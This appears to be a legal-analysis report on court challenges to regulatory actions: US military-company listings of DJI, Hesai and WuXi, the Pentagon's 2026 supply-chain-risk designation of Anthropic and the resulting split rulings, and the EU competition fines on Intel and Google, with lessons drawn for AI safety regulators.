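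| "Contributor" to the defence industry | Unsettled: the appeals court assumed that officials must prove a contribution separately | DJI, appeal |

Congress added "affiliated with" to Section 1260H in December 2024, so Xiaomi's best legal argument would probably fail today. On "receiving assistance", the judges mostly deferred to officials on facts, because they were deciding what officials could infer from an article. Since *Loper Bright*, agencies cannot count on the same deference about what "owned" means, so a regulator that wants a broad term would be wise to get the legislature to define it.

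DJI did win its appeal on the "contributor" finding. The Department's report had a section on how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but everything except the heading was blacked out in the public version. Friedman had upheld the finding using facts from elsewhere in the report and arguments from the government's lawyers. The appeals court reversed that ruling because nothing showed that officials had relied on those reasons, and sent the case back for the trial court to consider the classified explanation. The law allows the government to show such material to the judge but not the company, although the trial judge may give DJI or its lawyers some access.

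### The right to see the evidence first

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone, including a company, of liberty or property without due process. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company that invokes this protection over damage to its reputation must also show either that it lost a legal right or that the stigma has largely shut it out of its line of business.

DJI argued only the second of these, and lost because it still dominated the world drone market. Four days later, a different D.C. Circuit panel ruled for Hesai in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Judge Bradley Garcia wrote both opinions. Hesai had argued that listing automatically excluded it from certain government contracts and funding. The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted, but the court held that losing the right to be considered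 was enough. DJI had mentioned its own exclusion but forfeited the point by making no argument from it. It could probably still raise this against a later listing.

Before finalising a listing, the Department must now:

- tell the company that it intends to list it;
- disclose the unclassified material it plans to rely on;
- give the company a meaningful chance to respond, at least in writing.

The court took these steps from its earlier rulings on foreign terrorist organisations, which began in 2001. In 2014 it applied the same principles to a presidential order that blocked a company from buying four others.

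The government can withhold classified evidence on national security grounds, but it can skip advance notice only if it makes a "particularized" showing of why notice would do harm in that case. The court cited older cases that allowed the government to act without notice when it closed a foreign mission during a volatile diplomatic situation and when it seized a yacht that its owners could have moved or hidden. The Department argued that companies might use a warning to spin off assets or conceal their ownership. The judges were unconvinced, because Hesai was publicly traded and already knew from its first listing that the Department was interested in it.

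The government also argued that the error was harmless because Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the outcome. The court answered that it could not assume a response would have made no difference when Hesai had never had the chance to give one. That chance matters in judicial review because it lets a company put evidence into the record. If DJI had seen the subsidy article beforehand, it could have submitted its accounts instead of leaving its lawyers to deny the subsidies in a brief. Later that month, a federal judge in California cited the Hesai decision in a due process ruling for Anthropic over its exclusion from Pentagon supply chains.

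### Who actually came off the list

Hesai remains on the list despite its victory. The court left the 2024 listing in place while the Department provides the missing process, as it had in the terrorism cases, and the Department had already relisted the company in June 2026. DJI also remains listed while its case continues in the trial court. Quinn Emanuel's *Litigator of the Week* (2026), published by DJI's own law firm, acknowledges that both companies are still listed.

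WuXi did better because it asked for an injunction within three weeks of being listed and showed that customers were already leaving. Boasberg found that many would not come back, because moving drug production to a new supplier is slow and expensive to reverse. He set the company's security bond at $1, compared with Amazon's $42 million in the JEDI case, because the injunction did not force the government to buy anything. Another judge gave Alibaba a reprieve in July (Dent, 2026, *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*).

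The Department removed WuXi on 10 November 2026 to comply with the injunction, but reserved the right to list it again on other grounds. Any company that the Department listed in June without first disclosing its evidence can now make Hesai's argument. A company that wins on that argument alone will probably get a chance to respond while it stays on the list.

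## Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon supply chains

In March 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic, the American AI developer that makes the Claude models, a "supply chain risk". Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the step unprecedented. Officials relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a judge in California cancelled the designation under one statute, and in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, but for now the Department can keep Claude out of its systems.

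### The argument over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Its officials recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March 2026, according to the undisputed facts Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

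Anthropic gave the Department looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, such as allowing offensive cyber operations. But it barred the Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how officials used Claude on the Department's systems, and had no technical way to stop them.

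In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into all the Department's AI contracts. He objected to suppliers having a veto over lawful military actions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

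The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause, and said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk. He also raised the option of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than a risk to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

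### Announcement first, paperwork second

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies like the Department six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several agencies, including the State Department, started cutting off Claude that day or soon after.

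Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the risk analysis afterwards, in a four-page memorandum on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael, who was also negotiating for the Department, emailed Amodei about the contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Michael argued in the memorandum that outsiders cannot fully inspect an AI model, so the Department has to trust the company that makes it. A company that disapproved of a military operation might disable its model or change how it behaved. Michael thought this risk had been manageable until the negotiations, when Anthropic insisted on limits that went beyond the law, asked for a role in approving operations, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". An Anthropic executive had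 also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The Department had good reason to worry that the military might have to call a supplier in the middle of an operation, whatever the supplier's motives. Michael later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two limits.

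The evidence gave less support to the fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model that the Department has installed. It also said that each new version is a separate model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before use. The government did not dispute this in the California case and relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Amodei had also told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation the executive had asked about.

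### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based his determination on two laws with similar purposes but different wording:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
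| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation cancelled, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic couldn't bring all its claims before one judge. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days from the notice to file. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

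### The California ruling

Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she issued her final ruling, which favoured Anthropic on nearly every ground. She did not hold a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts.

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its speech. To prove retaliation, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

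The government argued that refusing a contract term is not speech. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned publicly on AI safety for years, and that the Department acted only when the company refused the clause. It also said that officials who wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements would not have kept negotiating with it.

Lin's answer relied mostly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had listed the company's dealings with the press in his memorandum as one reason its risk level had risen. The Department had accepted the same two limits for two years. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the announcements came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

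One step in Lin's reasoning is weaker. The government had written that it worried about hidden changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights, and Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the clause. But Hegseth had threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the clause, which suggests that accepting it would have been enough. This helps the government on retaliation, because it makes the contract look like the cause of the designation, but it hurts the government on everything else, because signing a contract would not make a real saboteur safe.

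Courts give the government more leeway to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that this leeway did not apply, because the President and Hegseth had gone far beyond ending a contract by barring Anthropic from the whole federal government and telling private companies not to deal with it. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient standard for employers and customers. At the hearing, the government's lawyer declined to say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional.

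Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Following the D.C. Circuit's Hesai decision from nine days earlier, she held that the designation had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to be considered for federal work. The government said that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures.

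The government also argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards. Lin accepted that urgency can justify acting before giving a warning, but she found no urgency here. The Department decides when to install a new version of Claude, so if its concern was about future versions, it had plenty of time to warn Anthropic. The evidence was not secret either, since the government later filed its whole record publicly. A warning would have given Anthropic a chance to correct Michael's belief that it could shut Claude down during an operation.

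Section 3252 defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacks, and held that it does not cover a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. The government asked for great deference, arguing that predicting such risk is part of the Department's expertise. Lin was willing to defer, but said officials had given no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

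Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors had no legal basis, as the government conceded. Its lawyers told the court that the designation was much narrower than the ban he had posted and, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Department.

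**Less intrusive measures.** Before using Section 3252, the Secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase in his documents without discussing any alternative, and he discussed none in the six identical letters he sent to the committees.

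The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help the Department do. The government's lawyers replied that this would not remove Claude from products that other contractors supply. The objection is serious because much of the Department's access to Claude came through other companies. But Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum, so the argument came too late to support the decision. Lin also noted that ordinary procurement rules already give agencies some control over subcontractors.

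The Department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment. Michael wrote this one, although he held a different post and was negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI supply chain assessments. However, nobody had changed the regulation. The government called this and the other procedural mistakes harmless, but Lin thought that fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

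The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one working day after Hegseth announced the decision. The government's reasons changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. The government also relied on a leaked message in which Amodei criticised the Department and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but the news article that revealed the message appeared on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination.

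Lin concluded that the designation was arbitrary and capricious and that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. She found further support in Michael's friendly email of 4 March and in the government's talks with Anthropic that spring about using Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. She thought the government would not have sought more of Anthropic's software if it had feared sabotage.

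The government asked the judge to leave the designation in force while the Department repaired it, as the D.C. Circuit had done in Hesai. She refused because Hesai involved only a procedural error, while this designation also failed on its substance. Anthropic won both cancellation of the designation and a permanent injunction (Gellis and Masnick, 2026, *supply chain risk*). The government won on the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on the claims against some agencies that had taken no final action. Under the ruling, the Department can still stop using Claude by lawful means.

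### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They held that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers.

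The majority gave the Department the usual extra deference on national security and accepted the concerns in Michael's memorandum as reasonable. Those concerns included Anthropic's refusal of the clause, its ability to change the model's behaviour, and the episode with the contractor.

The majority then had to decide what the law means by "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors, so the word implies ill intent. The judges disagreed. They read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out these definitions. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

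On this reading, a company can be a supply chain risk when it shapes what its product will do and so prevents the Department from using the product for a lawful purpose, even if it acts openly and for good reasons. The judges said they had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble". They wrote that the test "turns on *what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

Anthropic again said it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department will need new versions because it cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Lin had thought the Department's testing of new models addressed this concern well. Katsas and Rao were more sceptical that any model is predictable enough to rely on. At the May hearing, Katsas said that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called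 it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every advanced AI model, including the ones the Department would use instead. Anthropic's refusal of the clause, and the loss of trust that followed, set it apart. The majority's decision therefore depends on treating the refusal and the loss of trust as evidence of risk, which Lin had declined to do.

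The majority also required less consideration of alternatives, holding that once Hegseth had identified the risk, he could make a "clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

It then rejected Anthropic's procedural and constitutional claims:

- The Department had skipped advance notice by claiming urgency. The court held that any mistake was harmless, because the Department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June.
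- On due process, the court held that the need to act quickly allowed the Department to hear Anthropic after the exclusion.
- On free speech, the court agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential, and that the advocacy was not the cause.

The harmless-error ruling shows that a later hearing can make up for the lack of an earlier one. Hesai won on this point before another panel in August because it never had a chance to respond, whereas Anthropic did respond and lost. But Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was "final", so his refusal in June is weak evidence that an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

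The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, because that law uses narrower words. The two rulings therefore don't conflict on what a supply chain risk is, but they do conflict on speech and due process. Some of that difference may come from what each court was reviewing. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal exclusion under the 2018 law, while Lin also reviewed the President's post and Hegseth's ban on private dealings, the most openly punitive measures. But both courts considered the same memorandum, so they also disagreed about why Hegseth acted.

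### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. At the hearing in May, she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Her dissent is about the meaning of "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she thought it should take its meaning from them. Together with the law's legislative history, this convinced her that Congress was aiming at deliberately subversive acts that someone carries out by deception. A contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product does nothing of the kind. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gets this backwards, summarising her as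 arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition.)

Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA similarly complains that a law meant to protect against espionage now gives the government leverage in ordinary contract negotiations.

The text supports both readings of "manipulate", and the dispute would probably never have arisen if Congress had defined the word. It appears alongside words like "sabotage", which favours Henderson. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which favours the majority. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe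 a narrower threat.

### What the exclusion did while the cases ran

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the designation. On 8 April the same three judges, including Henderson, refused. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department obtains AI during the war with Iran. The court agreed to hear the case quickly, however, and held the hearing six weeks later.

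Lin's injunction continued to block the government-wide ban, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. But the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force, and it stopped defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon contracts, as MeriTalk reported. A company challenging similar orders in two separate cases has to win both to be free of them.

The Department had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's post in February. In early March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have been by the start of September. Neither court ordered the Department to keep using Claude, and Lin's March injunction expressly let it move to other AI providers. So even if Anthropic wins completely, it might not regain the business it lost in the meantime.

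It is harder to say how much business that was. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. But these estimates included the measures that Lin blocked. The government also pointed out in the summer that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. According to news reports in the California record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, started using Mythos in April.

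After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely. Dropping them entirely goes further than the exclusion requires, but for a contractor with a large Pentagon business and a choice of AI suppliers, it may be cheaper than tracking where staff use Claude.

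### The pending appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. These show that the court is willing to step in, but not how often it refuses. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

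In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 2 April, but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. When Lin issued her final decision in August, she refused the government's request for a seven-day delay, noting that the government had complied with her earlier order for five months without identifying any harm.

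A single answer would most likely come from the Supreme Court, particularly if the Ninth Circuit upholds Lin's ruling on retaliation and the D.C. Circuit leaves its own ruling in place.

### How much of this would apply to a safety regulator

An AI safety regulator would also have to act on predictions. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion although nobody showed that Anthropic had ever tampered with the Department's software. A civilian agency should expect somewhat less deference, because the majority relied heavily on the military's special position. But even Lin wanted only some specific reason to suspect sabotage, not proof that it would happen. A regulator with test results showing that a model helps users build weapons, for instance, would have much better evidence than Michael's memorandum contained.

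The wording of the law would matter just as much. Anthropic's conduct was the same in both cases, but "subvert" and "adversary" led one court to cancel the designation, while "manipulate" and "any person" led the other to uphold it. AI safety laws will often need to cover companies with good intentions, since a model can be dangerous even if its developer meant no harm. Legislators who intend this should say so explicitly, so that judges don't have to infer it.

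Lack of notice is the easiest problem to avoid. The Department disclosed its materials about two weeks after the exclusion and then took until June to answer Anthropic's response. It could have sent the same four-page memorandum before acting. A regulator would have a stronger case for acting first if a model were already causing harm, but it would still need to explain the urgency and hear the company's side soon afterwards.

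The comparison is weaker in other ways. The Department was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on a product, and it did not claim that Claude was unsafe for the public. A customer can usually buy from someone else, which is why the question of less intrusive measures was so awkward for Hegseth. A regulator has no contract to end, so its less intrusive options would be conditions on a model's release or limits on who can use it.

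A customer can also withdraw its complaint once the supplier accepts its terms. But if a regulator offered to drop a safety finding in exchange for an unrelated concession, the company would have strong evidence that the finding was not based on safety.

The retaliation claim is also unusual because officials supplied so much of the evidence themselves, by attacking the company's ideology on social media before writing their analysis. But AI developers often argue publicly about regulation, so many safety orders would fall on a company that had recently criticised the government. Such an order would be much easier to defend if the officials responsible had said nothing about the company's opinions and had finished their analysis before announcing the result.

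## Intel and Google: European competition fines

Anthropic got an appeals court ruling within seven months of its exclusion. Cases over the European Commission's competition fines take far longer. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009, and in 2026 they were still in court over a replacement fine less than a quarter of that size. The Commission also fined Google three times between 2017 and 2019. The Commission lost one of those cases but kept about four-fifths of the total fines.

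### Two kinds of payment

Intel makes processors, the chips that run a computer's programs. Between 1997 and 2007 it held roughly 70% or more of the market for x86 processors, the type that runs Windows. Its only serious rival, AMD, complained to the European Commission in October 2000.

The Commission decided in 2009 that Intel had abused its dominant position between 2002 and 2007 in two ways. Intel gave rebates to the computer makers Dell, HP, NEC and Lenovo on condition that they bought all or most of their processors from Intel. HP, for example, had to buy at least 95% of the processors for its business desktops from Intel. Intel also paid Media-Saturn, a large European electronics retailer, to sell only computers with Intel chips.

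The Commission called other, more blatant payments "naked restrictions". Intel paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, cancel or limit sales of particular computers that used AMD chips. Lenovo postponed its AMD notebooks in 2006 and then cancelled them.

Intel challenged the decision, and the case went up and down the EU courts:

| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | Commission | Fine of €1.06 billion |
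| June 2014 | General Court | Fine upheld in full |
| September 2017 | Court of Justice | 2014 ruling set aside, case sent back |
| January 2022 | General Court | Rebate findings and the whole fine annulled |
| September 2023 | Commission | New fine of €376 million for the naked restrictions |
| October 2024 | Court of Justice | 2022 annulment confirmed |
| December 2025 | General Court | New decision upheld, fine cut to €237 million |

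Intel has appealed the last of these rulings, and the EU published the appeal in April 2026, according to MLex's *Intel's EU court appeal against reduced €237m fine is published* (2026).

In 2014 the General Court reasoned that loyalty rebates from a dominant company are unlawful by nature, so the Commission did not have to show that they could harm competition. The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that if a company offers evidence that its rebates could not have shut out competitors, the Commission must examine the circumstances, including how dominant the company is, how much of the market the rebates covered, how large they were, how long they lasted, and whether the company was trying to exclude equally efficient rivals.

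The Commission examined the effect of Intel's rebates with an economic test that took up more than 500 numbered paragraphs of its decision, although it insisted that it did not need the test. The Court of Justice held that the test had still played an important role, so the General Court had to go back and consider Intel's objections to it.

### The as-efficient-competitor test

Competition regulators and courts are normally cautious about punishing low prices, because customers benefit from them. The as-efficient-competitor test checks whether a rival with the same costs as the dominant company could match that company's rebate without losing money.

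Matching the rebate is hard because the rival can compete for only part of each customer's orders. Dell, for example, would have bought many Intel processors whatever AMD offered. The contestable share is the part of a customer's demand that it is willing and able to move to another supplier. A customer that moves this share can lose its rebate on all its purchases, and the rival has to make up for the whole loss.

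Suppose a computer maker buys 1,000 processors at $100 each, and Intel gives back $5 per processor if the customer buys only from Intel. The rebate is worth $5,000. Suppose also that each processor costs $40 to make. (The Commission used "average avoidable cost", meaning the cost per unit that Intel would have saved by not making those processors.)

| Contestable share | Processors the rival can sell | Discount needed on each | Highest price it can charge | Can it cover its costs? |
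|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 71 | $70.42 | $29.58 | No |
| 10.4% | 104 | $48.08 | $51.92 | Yes |

The rival's highest price is the normal price minus the result of dividing the rebate per processor by the contestable share. In the first row, it is 100 − 5 ÷ 0.071. The rival breaks even at a contestable share of about 8.3%, which the Commission called the "required share". If the required share is higher than the contestable share, the rebate can shut out an equally efficient rival.

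The prices in this example are invented. The two percentages come from the Intel case, where the finding about Dell depended heavily on which was right.

### What went wrong in the calculation

The Commission took the 7.1% figure from a spreadsheet Dell prepared in January 2004, when it was thinking about buying from AMD. On this figure, Intel's rebates failed the test in nine of the 13 quarters. Intel pointed to a 2005 email in which a Dell executive said the company had assumed it could move about 25% of its volume to AMD within six to twelve months.

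The Commission told the court that an unbiased reading of the email implied a contestable share between 5.6% and 10.4%, which it considered consistent with 7.1%. This argument didn't help the Commission, because at 10.4% the rebates would have failed the test in only three quarters. In its decision, the Commission had calculated a share of 8.2% to 10.1% from what happened when Dell started buying from AMD in 2006.

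The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2022) holds that Intel's evidence raised enough doubt about the 7.1% figure, and that this doubt counted in Intel's favour, but it does not decide the correct figure. It also notes that Intel passed the test in the first four quarters even on the Commission's numbers, although the Commission's decision said the rebates could have shut out AMD throughout.

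The judges found errors for every other customer too:

- **HP.** The Commission had no figures for the first 11 months of the rebates. A table that was supposed to check the result over the whole of the first agreement turned out to use the same numbers as the three quarters that followed the gap.
- **NEC.** The Commission counted discounts worth up to $16.6 million in one quarter as a reward for loyalty. NEC's European subsidiary had told it in formal answers that only a $6 million marketing fund depended on how much NEC bought from Intel. The Commission then applied the result for that quarter to three years.
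- **Lenovo.** The Commission made mistakes in valuing benefits that Intel had provided in forms other than cash.
- **Media-Saturn.** Intel passed the ordinary test. It failed only after the Commission assumed that every computer maker supplying the retailer would also lose a rebate as large as NEC's. NEC supplied 4% of Media-Saturn's computers.

The Commission had also looked at only Dell's and HP's market shares, for three of the five years, and had not properly considered how long the rebates lasted. *Intel and the AEC test*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, concludes that the judgment sets a high standard of evidence for the Commission.

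The Commission tried to fix several of these problems by giving the court new calculations, but the judges refused to consider them because they were not in the decision. On appeal, the Commission argued that the General Court had reviewed the Commission's test wrongly, but the Court of Justice rejected every ground in 2024. According to *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024), the General Court did not have to work out whether the decision could stand on other reasoning that the Commission had not set out coherently.

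The judges did not find that the rebates were harmless, and some of the evidence looks bad for Intel. AMD once offered HP a million free processors, and HP took only 160,000. The Commission said at a hearing in 2020 that no reasonable business would turn down such an offer unless it feared Intel's reaction. Intel said too few customers wanted computers with AMD chips. The court called the Commission's explanation unsubstantiated and said it could not make up for reasons missing from the decision.

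A regulator that relies on a numerical test therefore has to defend every input, even if the law did not require the test. An AI safety order based on a model's benchmark score would probably face a similar challenge in the EU courts.

### Why Intel got the whole fine back

The finding on naked restrictions survived. The problem with paying a customer to cancel a rival's product is clear without an economic model. But in 2012 the General Court had asked the Commission how the rebates and the naked restrictions compared in value, in case the Court annulled only part of the decision. The Commission replied that it had assessed the conduct as a whole.

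Ten years later, the General Court said it could not tell how much of the fine was for the naked restrictions, so it cancelled all of it. The court could have set a new fine itself but left that to the Commission.

The Commission's new fine in September 2023 covered only the naked restrictions. Intel argued that the Commission should have sent it a new list of accusations first. The General Court disagreed, because the courts had already confirmed the infringement and only the amount of the fine was undecided. But it cut the fine by 37%. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025), it did so because the restrictions affected relatively few computers and there was a 12-month gap between some of them.

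If the Commission had stated in 2009 how much of the fine was for each kind of conduct, it might have kept part of the fine in 2022 and avoided the second round of litigation.

### Google's three fines

The Commission fined Google over three different parts of its search business:

| Case | What Google did | Fine | Latest ruling | Time since the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Favoured its own price-comparison service in search results | €2.42 billion, June 2017 | Upheld by the Court of Justice, September 2024 | 7 years |
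| Android | Made phone makers pre-install its search engine and browser | €4.34 billion, July 2018 | Upheld at €4.125 billion by the Court of Justice, July 2026 | 8 years |
| AdSense | Restricted websites from showing search adverts from rival suppliers | €1.49 billion, March 2019 | Annulled by the General Court, September 2024 | 5½ years |

In the Shopping case, Google showed its own price-comparison results at the top of the page, while its ranking algorithms pushed rival services down. According to the Commission's traffic figures, visits to some rivals fell suddenly after Google demoted them, by 85% in the UK and by up to 92% in Germany. Google lost in the General Court in 2021 and in the Court of Justice in 2024.

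The Android case was about three sets of contracts. To get a licence for Google's app store, the Play Store, phone makers had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser. They had to promise not to sell any devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved. Google also shared advertising revenue with phone makers and mobile networks that agreed not to pre-install a rival search engine on an agreed range of devices.

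In September 2022 the General Court annulled the finding on revenue sharing and upheld the rest. Unlike in the Intel case, it recalculated the fine itself, cutting it by about 5%. Google appealed on six grounds and lost on all of them. PPC Land's *Google loses efficiency test defense* calls this the end of a thirteen-year fight.

### Why Shopping and Android survived

In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Google's argument that the Commission had to prove the company's Android contracts could shut out an equally efficient competitor. The Court held that the Commission does not always need such proof, and that the General Court was entitled to do without it given how digital markets work.

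Intel's rebates lowered the price of its chips, so it made sense to ask whether an equally efficient rival could match them. Pre-installation works differently, because people tend to keep using the app that is already on their phone. The Commission found that in 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android phones, which came with Google Search, went through Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. Google argued that people preferred its search engine, but the courts found it had not shown that this explained the whole difference.

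The comparison is good but imperfect evidence, since people who bought Windows phones may already have liked Microsoft's products more. But if a regulator's main evidence is strong enough to prove the infringement, the regulator does not have to rule out every alternative explanation, and the company has to show why the evidence is unreliable. The Commission's evidence against Intel was not strong enough to shift that burden, because the 7.1% was an estimate and Dell's own executives had written down a different one.

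The parts of these decisions that failed in court mostly concerned paying for exclusivity or requiring it by contract. In the Android case, the General Court annulled only the findings on Google's revenue-sharing deals, the part of the case that most resembled Intel's rebates. In June 2022, the same court annulled a €997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm for paying Apple to use only its chips.

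The AdSense case, which fits this pattern as well, concerned clauses in Google's contracts with websites that displayed its search adverts. The General Court agreed with most of the Commission's findings, including that Google dominated the market, but found that the Commission had not considered all the relevant circumstances when it assessed how long the clauses lasted. Stibbe's *You win some, you lose some* explains that the Commission had not properly assessed whether the contracts locked websites in. According to The Brussels Times' *EU court annuls €1.5bn fine against Google over advertising platform*, the Commission had also failed to show that the clauses deterred innovation, helped Google keep its dominant position or might have harmed consumers.

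Exclusive deals are common and often harmless, so courts examine how much of the market they covered and for how long. The Commission made errors on these points in both the Intel and AdSense decisions. It adopted both before the General Court explained, in its 2022 Intel ruling, how closely judges would check this analysis, so its newer decisions may fare better in court.

### How often the Commission loses

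The Commission has done worse than usual in these cases. Paul, Weiss' *EU court reduces Intel's fine for naked restrictions in CPU market* describes full annulments as unusual and reductions as not uncommon. Of the four original fines on Intel and Google, the courts upheld one unchanged, reduced another slightly and cancelled two.

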